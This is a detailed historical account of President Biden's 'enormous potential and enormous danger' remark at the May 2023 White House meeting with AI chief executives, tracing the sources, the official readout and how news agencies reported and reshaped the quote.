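# Biden's "enormous potential and enormous danger" remark to AI chief executives, May 2023

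## The White House meeting of May 4, 2023

On May 4, 2023, President Joe Biden joined a meeting that Vice President Kamala Harris was chairing in the White House's Roosevelt Room and told the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger." O'Brien and Boak reported in the Associated Press article *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks* that he stayed only briefly.

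### Background

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, introducing the mass public to generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code on request. McCabe's *White House pushes tech CEOs to limit risks of AI*, published in The New York Times, described how many of the largest technology companies hurried to add chatbots to their products while investors put billions of dollars into AI startups. The ease of use that made the tools popular also worried people. In Fortune's *Biden warns tech execs that sell A.I. products* (2023), Rebecca Finley, who ran the industry-backed Partnership on AI, pointed to simple tools that can generate manipulative content and deepfakes (realistic synthetic images, audio or video).

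In April 2023, Biden said it "remains to be seen" whether AI is dangerous, but added that social media had already shown the harm a powerful technology can do without safeguards, according to KSL's *White House ends rally with Google, Microsoft, ChatGPT creators*. He was much blunter a month later, when he spoke to the executives of "enormous potential and enormous danger."

Geoffrey Hinton, a 75-year-old pioneer of neural networks, the technique underlying ChatGPT, had just left Google. In a New York Times interview on May 1, three days before the meeting, he expressed regret about his life's work and doubted that anyone could keep "bad actors" from misusing it, Fortune (2023) reported. The same day, he disputed the suggestion that he had quit to criticize Google. In a post reproduced in Neowin's *Geoffrey Hinton, the "Godfather of AI", has departed Google* (2023), he explained that he wanted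 to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly."

Hinton worried about problems in the next few years, such as fake images that nobody can tell from real ones, and about AI slipping out of human control. "How do you control something that's more intelligent than you?" he asked in an interview that KSL quoted that week. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had spoken with Hinton shortly before Hinton left the company, and attended Thursday's meeting in the Roosevelt Room.

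### The invitation

Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote to the chief executives before the meeting. She proposed that both sides talk openly about the dangers they saw in "current and near-term AI development", ways to reduce those risks, and ways to work together to protect the public. Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) quoted her message two days before the meeting. The executives also knew the president's main demand before they arrived. Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023) quoted another line, about Biden's expectation that "companies like yours must make sure their products are safe" before the public gets them.

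"Current and near-term" leaves out a lot of what Hinton was talking about. A senior official filled in the phrase on the evening of May 3, in a call with reporters who could quote her but not name her. The transcript is the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). One reporter asked about ways AI might "go haywire." The official answered with a list:

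- safety and security, from self-driving vehicles to cyberattacks
- civil rights, such as bias in housing and hiring decisions
- privacy, such as real-time surveillance
- trust in democracy, which deepfakes could damage
- jobs, as automation reaches fields that once looked immune

Nearly everything there was a harm that existing systems could already cause, or soon would. The official argued for starting with these harms, telling reporters that mitigating them would "provide the basis for effective responses" to the much more powerful technologies likely to follow. Her argument is partly persuasive. A habit of testing systems before release would help with both kinds of risk, but it is much less clear that work on biased hiring software would help anyone control an AI system that can outwit its makers.

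Another reporter asked whether the administration trusted these companies to check their own products, given Silicon Valley's record with social media. The official didn't answer yes or no, but she said many of the companies had spoken about their responsibilities and the administration wanted to discuss how they would fulfill those pledges.

### In the Roosevelt Room

The meeting began at 11:45 a.m., according to Bose and Shepardson's Reuters story *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*. News accounts differ on how long it lasted. Four chief executives attended: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, and Sundar Pichai of Google and its parent company, Alphabet.

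Harris brought Prabhakar and eight other officials: Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, White House chief of staff Jeff Zients and his deputy Bruce Reed, senior adviser Mike Donilon, national security adviser Jake Sullivan, domestic policy adviser Susan Rice, National Economic Council director Lael Brainard and White House counsel Stuart Delery. Donilon was the only one of them missing from the attendance list Axios published beforehand. Biden was on neither that list nor the official list of participants released afterwards. Fung reported for CNN, in *Biden administration unveils an AI plan ahead of meeting with tech CEOs*, that a person familiar with the matter called his appearance a surprise visit.

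The White House kept reporters out of the discussion, so almost everything publicly known about it comes from the White House's own readout, an official summary issued after the meeting. As host, the White House had an obvious interest in looking both firm and constructive.

In its readout, the White House wrote that Biden and Harris had pressed the companies to mitigate "both the current and potential risks" of AI to individuals, society and national security. "Potential" is slightly broader than "near-term," the term used in the invitation, but the risks named in the readout were close to those the official had listed the night before: safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. The readout does not mention loss of control over AI, and if anyone raised Hinton's warning, the White House left it out.

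The readout lists three topics of discussion, including the need for companies to be more transparent about their systems with policymakers and the public. OpenAI and some others had been secretive about their training data, O'Brien and Boak noted, which made it harder to work out why a chatbot gave false or biased answers, or whether it drew on copyrighted work. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told them that companies worried about liability might have little incentive to keep careful track of their data. If she was right, missing records as well as reluctance would limit how open companies could be.

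The participants also discussed ways to check that AI systems are safe, secure and effective. The last topic was how to protect these systems from attackers and malicious users.

The companies and the officials agreed that safeguards needed more work, and the executives committed to keep engaging with the administration. The readout contains no deadline and no specific measure that any of the four companies promised to take as a result of the meeting. Fung reported that press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre described the conversation to reporters as "honest" and "frank," and cited the guest list as evidence of how seriously the White House took the subject.

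In her own, sharper statement that day, *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) recounted telling the executives that the private sector has an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for the safety and security of its products. No federal statute required a company to prove a chatbot safe before releasing it, but Harris wrote that every company must comply with existing laws. Four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, had made the same point in a joint statement a week earlier. They intended to apply their existing consumer protection, employment and civil rights powers to harms from AI.

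Harris also wrote that she and Biden were committed to "advancing potential new regulations and supporting new legislation." This went somewhat further than what the official had said on the press call. Asked whether regulation would come up at the meeting, the official had talked about cooperation with Europe and the need for Congress to act.

The executives said less in public. Before the meeting, Altman told reporters that the White House wanted to "get it right," and that regulating AI would be a challenge but one he was sure "we can handle," according to Bose and Shepardson. Asked afterward whether the companies agreed with one another on regulation, he replied, without elaborating, "We're surprisingly on the same page on what needs to happen," according to the later version of the story, Reuters' *Biden meets Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*.

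### The package announced that morning

The administration announced three measures hours before the executives arrived. *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (White House, 2023) gives the exact terms.

The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, would spend $140 million on seven new National AI Research Institutes, about $20 million each. These institutes bring together universities, federal agencies and companies for research on areas such as climate, agriculture, energy, public health, education and cybersecurity. The new ones would raise the number of institutes to 25 and total funding to half a billion dollars, according to the official on the press call.

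The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how federal agencies spend and operate, would publish draft rules that summer on how agencies develop, buy and use AI systems, and would invite public comment. Fung pointed out that the government is a very large customer, so its purchasing terms might shape what companies build.

The remaining measure was a public test. Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI committed to open their models to outside testers in August at DEF CON, a large annual hacker convention in Las Vegas, on a platform built by Scale AI. Thousands of participants would look for faults, a practice called red-teaming, and report them to the companies to fix. They would judge the models against two documents the administration had already issued. The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, from October 2022, set out principles on matters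 such as privacy and discrimination. The AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, was the Commerce Department's voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

O'Brien and Boak reported that Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the weekend hacking event was a novel way to test for risks, but probably less thorough than a prolonged audit. On the press call, a reporter had asked whether the testing would continue as new products came out or happen only once. The official called it "an important first step" and did not elaborate.

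None of the three measures placed a new legal duty on the companies in the Roosevelt Room. The first funded research, the second bound the government, and the third was voluntary for the companies. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal-leaning think tank, told the Associated Press that the White House needed to act more strongly because companies were already building these systems into thousands of consumer applications. He thought the next couple of months would determine whether the United States led on AI rules or ceded the lead to others, as it had on privacy.

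### Who was not there

Everyone at the table either worked for the administration or ran an AI company. No independent AI ethics researcher attended, nor did anyone from a labor union or civil rights group. This was an odd group for a discussion of bias, surveillance and lost jobs, since the people who had studied those harms, or stood to suffer them, were not there to contradict what the executives told the vice president. The companies were also lobbying in Washington and abroad, suggesting possible regulation while stressing the importance of letting them keep developing the technology, according to a Washington Post story that The Spokesman-Review carried.

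Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, was also absent. Mollman (2023), in *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*, called this a "glaring omission" and noted that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had mentioned AI more than 20 times in his opening presentation on an earnings call the week before. An administration official told CNN that the meeting "was focused on companies currently leading in the space," particularly in consumer products. Meta declined to comment to CNN.

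The explanation is reasonable for Meta. Zuckerberg had called AI the company's "single largest investment," but, as Fung pointed out, Meta had no product like ChatGPT on offer at the time. The explanation fits Anthropic less well, because in May 2023 Anthropic offered its model, Claude, mainly to businesses and had not yet opened its own chatbot site to the public. The White House probably gave more weight to "leading in the space" than to "consumer-facing." It also did not invite Hugging Face, Nvidia or Stability AI, all of which had signed up for the DEF CON test.

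The administration said it was talking separately to the outsiders who were not at the meeting. The official on the press call had described "constant contact" with nonprofits and academic experts as well as companies, and the readout described the meeting as part of a broader effort. Two later events gave the administration's claim some support.

On June 20, less than seven weeks after the meeting with the executives, Biden met eight outside experts at the Fairmont hotel in San Francisco. The White House press pool (2023) list included Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, known for her work on racial and gender bias in AI; Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, a prominent critic of social media companies; and Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media. The others were the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich, the AI researchers Fei-Fei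 Li and Oren Etzioni, the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna, and Sal Khan, founder of the online teaching site Khan Academy. A White House official quoted by MeriTalk said some of the experts had been outspoken about AI's effects on jobs, children and bias, while others understood what it could do for education and medicine.

Biden told the group "I have a lot to learn" and then asked the press to leave (Biden, *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). He began speaking at 1:13 p.m. and his motorcade left the hotel at 2:50, so the experts may well have had more of his time than the chief executives got in May. The trip was also for fundraising. The day before, Biden had attended two fundraisers in the area, one co-hosted by Reid Hoffman, an early investor in OpenAI and a member of Microsoft's board (Los Angeles Times, *In San Francisco,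 Biden says AI has 'enormous promise'*, 2023).

Harris held the other meeting in July, with ten leaders of consumer, labor and civil rights groups. They included Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, Maya Wiley of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, and Jo Ann Jenkins of AARP, which represents older Americans. The White House's *Readout of Vice President Harris's Meeting* lists cases they raised: AI-enabled scams aimed at the elderly, women who lost out on job interviews because of a biased algorithm, and warehouse workers who skipped breaks because automated trackers monitored them. Harris rejected what she called the "false choice" between innovation and protecting the public. CyberScoop's *Civil society, labor and rights groups express concerns about AI* reported that she also told them "we should not dampen or in any way slow down innovation" that improves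 people's lives.

These meetings answer the complaint that the White House listened only to industry, but they don't fully answer the complaint about May 4. The heads of the four companies attended neither meeting, and the critics never got to question them in person.

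## What Biden said and how the White House released it

Biden spoke about fifty words in the video that the White House released. He began, "I just came by to say thanks," and then told the executives, "What you're doing has enormous potential and enormous danger." He added, "I know you understand that," and said he hoped they could "educate us" about what they thought was "most needed to protect the society as well as to the advancement." He finished by calling this "really really important."

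That wording comes mainly from BreezyScroll's *Biden talks with leading tech CEOs to reduce the risks*. The article is not an ideal source, because it misspells Altman's name and omits Amodei from its list of the executives present. But O'Brien and Boak took the sentence about danger from the same video and also quoted "educate us", so the most important parts are reliable.

Biden's request is a little garbled because he didn't say what "the advancement" referred to. O'Brien and Boak took him to be asking what would protect and advance society. He could also have meant the advancement of AI, since the grammar allows either reading. In that case, he was asking the executives how to protect the public while their work continued.

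Readers should be able to check the wording against the video. The @POTUS account passed to the next administration in January 2025, but the National Archives keeps Biden's posts public under the name @POTUS46Archive, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Archived Social Media*. The video covers only the part of the visit that the White House chose to post.

### From the closed room to Twitter

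No reporter heard Biden speak to the executives. Christopher Kane of the Washington Blade was on pool duty that day, sending notes on the president's movements to the rest of the White House press corps. Kane (2023), in *Pool Reports of May 4, 2023*, reported the visit at 12:57 p.m. under the heading "From the WH", so he was passing on a White House notice and had not seen the visit himself. The notice had one sentence on the president dropping by, followed by a list of participants, and contained no quotations.

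The White House's use of the past tense, that Biden "dropped by," helps date the remark. The meeting began at 11:45, so he must have walked in during the first 72 minutes.

Press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre began her daily briefing at 1:25 p.m. Most of it concerned an alleged drone attack on the Kremlin and the risk of a U.S. debt default. Late in the session, a reporter mentioned Biden's stop at an AI meeting and asked for his views on the subject. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre replied that she hadn't "asked him about his thoughts on it." She reminded reporters that they had heard a little from him in April, then said more generally that AI was among the most powerful technologies of the time and that "we must mitigate the risk."

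This was an obvious chance to repeat what the president had just told the executives, but she didn't. She may not have known what he said. Another reporter asked whether the White House wanted regulators to inspect AI products before release, and she answered that she would not "get ahead of the readout," so the official summary had evidently not yet been released. She then listed the three discussion topics that later appeared in it, in nearly the same words, so she probably had a draft in front of her.

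The briefing ended at 2:22. Eight minutes later the White House called a lid, its signal that reporters should expect no more public events from the president that day. None of the seven pool reports Kane had sent by then quoted Biden on AI.

The public learned of the remark from a video posted on Biden's own Twitter account the same day. The exact time is uncertain. Two reporters at the briefing asked about the meeting, and one of them asked what Biden thought of AI, but nobody mentioned "enormous danger." If the video had been up for long, one of the two would probably have quoted it. The video was more likely posted after the briefing than before it, but this is a guess based only on the phrase not coming up.

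### The spoken words and the written ones

The White House posted the video with a written message, which Smithsonian Magazine's *White House Urges A.I. Leaders to Consider the Technology's Risks* (2023) reproduced. In it, Biden called AI one of the most powerful tools of the time and wrote that "to seize its opportunities, we must first mitigate its risks." He said he had dropped by to touch on the importance of "innovating responsibly and protecting people's rights and safety."

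The message closely matches the line Jean-Pierre had used at the briefing, including the words "seize" and "mitigate," so staff presumably prepared both. It differs more from what Biden says in the video underneath it, replacing "danger" with "risks" and "potential" with "opportunities." The message also puts dealing with the risks first, whereas Biden gave neither potential nor danger priority. It leaves out his thanks to the executives and his request for their advice.

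The White House readout differs even more from the recorded remarks. According to the readout, Biden came to underscore the companies' "fundamental responsibility" for checking the safety and security of their products before release. He says nothing about this in the fifty words on the video. He may have said it before the video starts or after it stops, or staff may have written down the planned purpose of the visit regardless of what he said.

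There is some reason to suspect the staff version, because the sentence predates the meeting. Biden had told his science advisers on April 4 that tech companies have a responsibility to make sure their products are safe "before making them public," and the invitation to the executives included the same demand. On June 20, according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Seizing the Opportunities and Managing the Risks* (2023), he recalled that he and Harris had convened the chief executives in May "to underscore their responsibility" for safe products. He gave much the same account on July 21, again using the verb "underscore." He may still have made the point in person on May 4, but the readout would probably have contained the sentence either way.

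These later accounts gave Biden a larger part in the meeting. According to the readout, Harris and senior officials met the executives and the president dropped by. By June, Biden was saying that "Kamala and I" had convened them.

### What "enormous danger" meant

The subject of Biden's sentence is "what you're doing." He was talking to the heads of four companies about their work, rather than judging AI in general. The phrase could cover the models already on sale, the more powerful ones under development, or the speed at which the companies were releasing them.

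Biden did not say what the danger was, when it might arise, or who might get hurt. The readout's list of risks, from safety to jobs and democratic values, is a fair guide to his administration's concerns, but he did not recite it in the video.

On June 1, four weeks later, Biden told graduates of the US Air Force Academy that he had met eight leading AI scientists in the Oval Office, and that some were "very worried that AI can actually overtake human thinking and planning," Fox News reported. This is far more specific than anything in the May 4 video, and close to Geoffrey Hinton's fear of AI slipping out of human control. Biden had therefore heard the idea by June, but the remark doesn't establish what he had in mind on May 4, and he was reporting the scientists' worry without saying that he shared it.

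Biden's remark was strongly worded but was not a typical warning. "Danger" is a strong word to use to people about their own work, and Biden said that the work "has" danger, not that it might. He also called the danger "enormous", the same adjective he used for the potential. But someone giving a warning normally says what to avoid or what will happen otherwise, and Biden did neither. He made no demand and mentioned no penalty or law. He also softened the remark considerably by adding "I know you understand that", which assumed that his listeners already agreed. Harris came much closer to warning the companies when she told them that they had a legal responsibility for their products.

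Much of the wording is polite. Biden had walked into a meeting that someone else was chairing, thanked the guests and said he hoped to learn from them. He would later tell the experts in San Francisco that he had a lot to learn. But he went beyond courtesy when he mentioned the danger as well as the potential and asked what was needed to protect society. That was a substantive question, though an odd one to put only to the companies whose work had created the need for protection.

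The White House kept reporters out, recorded the president itself and published a short clip, so it deliberately let the public hear the remark. It is much less clear whether anyone wrote the remark for the public. The wording "protect the society as well as to the advancement" sounds unscripted. If aides had planned "enormous danger" as the message of the day, they probably would have included it in the pool notice, the readout or the text of the post, all of which they controlled.

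The simplest explanation for all this is that Biden made a courteous, mostly unscripted request for advice from people whose work he thought was both promising and dangerous, and his staff then saw that a video of it would be useful. Showing the president telling AI executives in person that their work was dangerous made the administration look alert without committing it to anything new.

### April, May and July

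A month earlier Biden had been more guarded. On April 4 he opened a meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, with remarks in front of the press. He said AI could help with disease and climate change but also carried potential risks "to our society, to our economy, to our national security." As he finished, a reporter asked whether he thought AI was dangerous. His full answer was "It remains to be seen. It could be," according to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden in Meeting with the President's Council of Advisors* (2023).

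People usually quote only the first half of Biden's April answer. The second half, "It could be," is closer to May's "enormous danger," though still milder. His tone clearly changed between the two remarks, and he may have grown more worried, but the circumstances also differed. In April he was answering a reporter's yes-or-no question about the technology on the record, and a flat "yes" would have made headlines. In May he was speaking to people who built the technology and, he assumed, knew its dangers.

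Biden's July wording suggests that his language about AI risk did not harden steadily. On July 21, he returned to the Roosevelt Room to announce voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. According to the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he said that AI held an enormous promise of "risk to our society and our economy and our national security," but also "incredible opportunities." He had named the same three areas of risk in the same order in April. Later in the speech, he spoke of threats to democracy that emerging technologies "don't have to, but can pose," which is close to his "could be" in April. He closed on the "enormous, enormous potential upside."

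Biden did not use the word "danger" in the July speech. Of these three occasions, he was bluntest on May 4, the only one with no reporters in the room.

### Biden's own use of ChatGPT

The reporter who asked for Biden's views on AI also asked what he had typed into ChatGPT. Jean-Pierre's answer left it unclear whether Biden had used the chatbot. She said "Yes" as she acknowledged that people had wanted to know, but then said only that he had been "extensively briefed" on it and knew how it worked.

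Another official was more direct, telling Reuters on condition of anonymity that Biden had "experimented with it." O'Brien and Boak also reported White House officials as saying that he had tried it. So he had probably used ChatGPT at least once by May 4. The officials did not say when he used it, what he asked, or how he reacted to the answers, and nothing connects his use of it to what he told the executives.

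### What the White House has not published

The White House has not released anything Biden said during the visit outside the video, or any reply from Altman, Amodei, Nadella or Pichai. Biden had asked them what was "most needed" to protect society, and any answer they gave would be more useful to historians than his remark.

The White House's files on the meeting may eventually help. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, a president's official records belong to the public, and the National Archives took custody of Biden's on January 20, 2025. The public can request them from January 20, 2030, according to the Biden Presidential Library's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although the library may open some sooner. Requests for the records of Harris, who chaired the meeting, open on the same date. The most useful record would be the uncut video, if it survives, followed by any notes taken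 in the room.

Some of the paperwork may be available sooner. Arati Prabhakar's Office of Science and Technology Policy sent the invitations, and the Biden Presidential Library notes that this office comes under a separate law. The five-year wait applies to presidential records, so people can ask for the office's files earlier, although agencies can withhold a good deal.

The 2030 date is less certain than it was. In spring 2026 the Justice Department moved to invalidate the Presidential Records Act, and the Trump administration argues that papers created in the White House belong to the president, as NPR's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) reported. Judge John Bates ruled against the administration and ordered most White House employees to keep preserving their records, according to CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law*. A federal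 appeals court heard the case on October 16, 2026, and the judges pressed the government's lawyer on the limits of a president's power over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. The dispute is about Trump's papers, and the National Archives already holds Biden's. But the public's right to request Biden's files in 2030 rests on the same law, and a ruling that struck down the law could put that right in doubt.

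## How the remark was reported and retold

Most readers probably learned of Biden's remark through a news agency such as the Associated Press (AP), Agence France-Presse (AFP) or Reuters, whose stories many other outlets print. Agencies rewrite a story several times on a busy day, and each outlet prints whichever version it has. Many of those copies are still online, so the revisions are fairly easy to follow. A reader on May 4 could easily have missed "enormous danger", depending on which agency their newspaper used and when it picked up the story.

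### The first-day stories

An AP story stamped 12:22 p.m. still described the meeting as upcoming, although it was due to start at 11:45. *Vice President Kamala Harris is meeting with the chiefs of Google* (O'Brien and Boak, 2023) mentioned the president only for what he had said about AI in April. The finished story added his visit and the sentence about danger, and credited the quotation to the video on his Twitter account. Euronews (2023) ran those paragraphs almost unchanged. A one-paragraph summary of the AP story on a local radio station's site includes the visit and the quotation but not the video, so someone reading only the summary could reasonably assume that a reporter had been in the room.

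AFP's story went through at least three versions. The earliest, *White House summons tech giants over AI dangers* (AFP, 2023), quotes Altman on his way into the building and does not mention a presidential visit. The next version (AFP, 2023), which the Hong Kong broadcaster RTHK carried, includes Harris's statement and reports that Biden "briefly dropped by," but still does not quote him. The full version, *W. House says tech giants have 'moral' duty on AI* (Pigman and Chapman, 2023), quotes more of Biden's remarks than AP did, including "I know you understand that," and credits a video "posted later by the White House."

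The middle version gives a slight clue about when the video appeared. Harris issued her statement after the meeting, and AFP evidently had that statement before it used the clip. That fits with the White House posting the video in the afternoon, though AFP's reporters may have been slow to notice it.

Reuters left the remark out of two versions of its story written after it learned of Biden's visit, and a copy of the Reuters text stamped May 9, five days after the meeting, doesn't contain it either. Reuters relied on the White House readout for Biden's part in the discussion. The New York Times story that The Spokesman-Review reprinted also has no quotation from the visit. McCabe wrote only that Biden "briefly stopped by," and attributed that to the administration. Newspapers that reprint Times stories often use an early version, so the Times may have added the remark on its own site later.

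The BBC's story, which Saudi Gazette reprinted as *Big Tech bosses told to protect public from AI risks* (2023), did not mention Biden and attributed all the warnings to the White House and Harris. An Al Jazeera story, which The Ghana Report reprinted as *White House tells tech CEOs they have ‘moral duty’ on AI*, quoted Biden and reported that he attended briefly and that Harris had issued the invitation.

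### "Met with" or "summoned"

AP wrote that Harris "met with" the executives. AFP wrote that the White House had "summoned" them, and later that Harris had. The BBC used "summoned" too.

"Summoned" is a bit strong. According to McCabe, Arati Prabhakar had sent the executives an invitation to a "frank discussion". They were free to decline, although it would have been hard for a chief executive to turn down the vice president. AFP also wrote that the White House was "afraid that companies are running blindly into" a harmful technology, but did not attribute this to any official. Some people there may well have had that fear, but O'Brien and Boak described the White House's approach that day as collaborative, and the three measures it announced that morning support their description.

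In their AFP report, Pigman and Chapman first quoted Harris saying that companies must obey the law and make sure their products are safe. They then wrote that Biden "also insisted on that point" and quoted his sentence about enormous potential and danger. Biden does not insist on that point in the video. AFP may have taken the insistence from the readout, in which case it used a quotation from one source as evidence for a claim from another. Newspapers that printed the full AFP text repeated the mismatch, including the Philippine Daily Inquirer on its site, under the headline *White House says tech giants have ‘moral’ duty on AI*.

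Reuters went further in the same direction, giving Biden a larger part in each version of its report over a single day. Its preview, reprinted as Prothom Alo's *White House to meet Microsoft, Google CEOs on AI dangers*, began with the White House as host. The next version opened with Biden, who "attended" a meeting and, further down, "dropped by" it. The last version omitted "dropped by" and reported that Biden met the chief executives and made clear that their products must be safe before release. Reuters never quoted anything he said to the executives.

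Reuters also reported, citing the White House, that Biden told "the officials", presumably the executives, to mitigate the risks of AI. The official text, *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs* (The American Presidency Project, 2023), attributes that point to the president and vice president together, without indicating which of them said what.

AP and Reuters therefore described Biden's part in the meeting rather differently. In AP's account, he looked in on Harris's meeting and hoped the guests could educate him, while in Reuters' he met the chief executives and told them what they must do. Both agencies reported their sources fairly closely, but the video is better evidence of what he said than the readout, because it records his words.

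### "Moral duty"

Several headlines that week said the White House had told the companies about a "moral duty." Harris's published statement doesn't contain that phrase, but refers to an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility." AFP's *White House says tech giants have ‘moral’ duty on potential AI dangers*, as printed by the South China Morning Post, puts only "moral" in quotation marks and paraphrases "responsibility" as "duty." The Ghana Report's headline puts both words in quotation marks, which turns the paraphrase into a quotation.

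AFP's headline replaced "responsibility" with "duty," which does little harm. Leaving out "legal" matters more, because a company can ignore a moral duty but has to worry about a legal one, and Harris's next sentence was about complying with existing law. AFP quoted that sentence further down, but someone who read only the headline would have thought she was appealing to the companies' consciences. Reuters chose "legal" from the same phrase and reported that she had told the executives they had a "legal responsibility," so its readers might have expected lawsuits.

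TRT World's *Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about artificial intelligence risks* combines text from AP, AFP and Reuters. It opens with AP's first sentence, altered to say that Biden and Harris together "have met with" the executives. The line under the headline repeats the "moral" duty from AFP but attributes it to "top US leadership." The photo caption repeats Reuters' slip about Biden telling "officials" to mitigate risks. Biden's larger role was already in AP's headline, "Biden, Harris meet with CEOs about AI risks," although the story beneath it began with Harris alone.

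### What changed in the retelling

Every account that quoted the sentence in 2023 kept both the potential and the danger, in that order. This is slightly surprising, since "Biden warns of 'enormous danger'" would have been an easy headline to write. The accounts differed in the words they put around the quotation and in how they described what Biden was doing at the meeting.

The most misleading opening belongs to an Ars Technica story, which survives in a copy as Creative Collaboration's *President Biden meets with AI CEOs at the White House* (2023). Its first sentence says Biden "held a meeting" with the executives, which wrongly implies that he hosted it. The photograph at the top shows a different meeting in the same room, the Roosevelt Room, where Biden and Harris met with cabinet members on May 5, as the caption correctly states. Several paragraphs later, the story explains that Harris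 chaired the AI meeting and that the video shows Biden "dropping by." It then quotes his words almost in full, starting with "I just came by to say thanks." A reader who finished the article would have been better informed than one who relied on AP.

MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, changed the remark more than anyone else did. It wrote that Biden noted "that AI 'has enormous potential and enormous danger.'" The quoted words are accurate, but MeriTalk replaced "what you're doing" with "AI." This turns a comment on the executives' own work into one about a technology, and no longer suggests that they have any particular responsibility for the danger. It also makes the May 4 remark look like a direct answer to the question Biden had avoided in April, whether AI is dangerous. MeriTalk quoted the rest of the remark at length, including the request for advice, so the change was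 probably a convenient way to start a sentence.

Two smaller differences are harmless. BreezyScroll quotes Biden as asking what would protect "the society," while AFP, MeriTalk and the Ars Technica copy all have "society." Either BreezyScroll added "the" or the others removed it, but the meaning is the same. The Ars Technica copy also puts a dash before "and enormous danger," suggesting a dramatic pause that Biden may or may not have made.

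O'Brien and Boak of AP reported the request to "educate us" first and the sentence about danger second, the reverse of the video. This order ends on the danger, and AP left out the reassurance and the thanks. A news story has to be short, and this one didn't misquote Biden, but it makes him sound sterner than he does in the clip.

Two critics of the meeting responded in tweets to other statements by Biden, and neither mentioned the danger. Elizabeth Renieris, an AI ethics researcher at Oxford, answered the question Biden had put to the executives. In a tweet that Creative Collaboration reproduced, she told him that these were "not the people who can tell us" what was most needed to protect society. Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, objected to the president calling on the executives to "protect people's rights." That phrase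 comes from the written message above the video.

By June 20, AP had shortened the episode to one sentence. Boak (2023), in *Biden is calling in all the AI bigwigs*, wrote that Biden's administration had "brought together tech CEOs" in May, "with the Democratic president telling them" about the potential and the danger. The wording is defensible, but it leaves out Harris and how brief Biden's visit was, so a newcomer would picture him running the meeting. CNN's Jeremy Diamond was both brief and accurate in his story the same day, which used the phrase "after dropping by a meeting", as excerpted by The American Presidency Project.

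Boak's article appeared at 9:30 that morning, hours before Biden told the experts in San Francisco that he and Harris had "convened" the executives, so AP didn't get its version from that speech. Biden's claim is harder to excuse than AP's shorthand, since his own account had posted on May 4 that he "dropped by," as BreezyScroll quoted it. Although a president can fairly take credit for a meeting his staff arranged, as politicians often do, "convened" recasts a visit to someone else's meeting as a joint initiative.

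The visit's brevity also let people with opposite views of Biden interpret it to fit those views. Before anyone knew he would attend, Fox News had reported that he had a light schedule and was letting Harris take the lead on AI. Liberty Nation, a conservative site, later called the visit a "proof-of-life moment" and wrote that he said "hey" to the guests, a word that doesn't appear in the published versions of his remarks. It then quoted the sentence about potential and danger correctly. Asia Business Daily's *Biden Makes Surprise Visit to White House AI Meeting* treated the same few minutes as a symbol of how seriously the administration took AI. Both interpretations rested on little evidence. The official schedule, which Mondaq (2023) reproduced, listed the AI meeting under Harris's name, not Biden's, but presidents often drop in on meetings that aren't on their public schedules.

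### How long the meeting lasted

Reuters called it a "two-hour meeting," and The Ghana Report gives the same figure. McCabe wrote that it lasted "more than an hour." Both could be right, but few reporters who knew that a meeting had lasted two hours would write "more than an hour."

Reuters' figure of two hours was probably the planned length of the meeting. It appears in an early version of the report, Dunya News' *AI dangers disturb White House*, where the two-hour meeting "will include" the chief executives. Later versions change the verb to "includes" and then "included" but keep the number, so it can't have been a measurement of how long the meeting took. Liberty Nation's "hours-long discussion" may be a loose retelling of the same estimate.

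The timed documents are clearer about when the meeting started than when it ended. Harris's schedule and Reuters both give a start time of 11:45 a.m., so a two-hour meeting would have ended at 1:45 p.m. The White House notice that Kane passed on at 12:57 p.m. was about Biden's visit and did not indicate whether the others were still talking. If they had already finished, the meeting lasted at most 72 minutes, which would fit McCabe's account well. Otherwise, it could have run for the full two hours.

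Harris's travel that afternoon might narrow this down. Fox News reported that she was due to leave for a small-business event in Richmond, Virginia, after the meeting, so a record of when she left the White House would show the latest the meeting could have ended. Without that record, "more than an hour" is the safer figure.

### Since 2023

The remark seems to have been quoted little after 2023. No book, academic paper or news report from 2024 to 2026 that quotes it has turned up, so it is unclear whether later writers keep both halves of the sentence or remember that Biden was only visiting. Someone may well have quoted it in print or behind a paywall, but it hasn't become a standard quotation in writing about AI policy.

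Later accounts of the meeting tended to focus on Harris, who became the Democratic candidate for president in 2024, when journalists went looking for her record on AI. The Hindu's *U.S. Presidential Election 2024* recalled her warning the executives of a "moral" obligation. Tech.co's *What Kamala Harris's "Friendly" Relationship With Big Tech Could Mean* quoted her phrase as "moral, legal responsibility," omitting "ethical." Harris's words were more useful to these writers than Biden's, partly because she was the candidate and partly because she had told the companies they were responsible for something, while he had mostly asked them a question.

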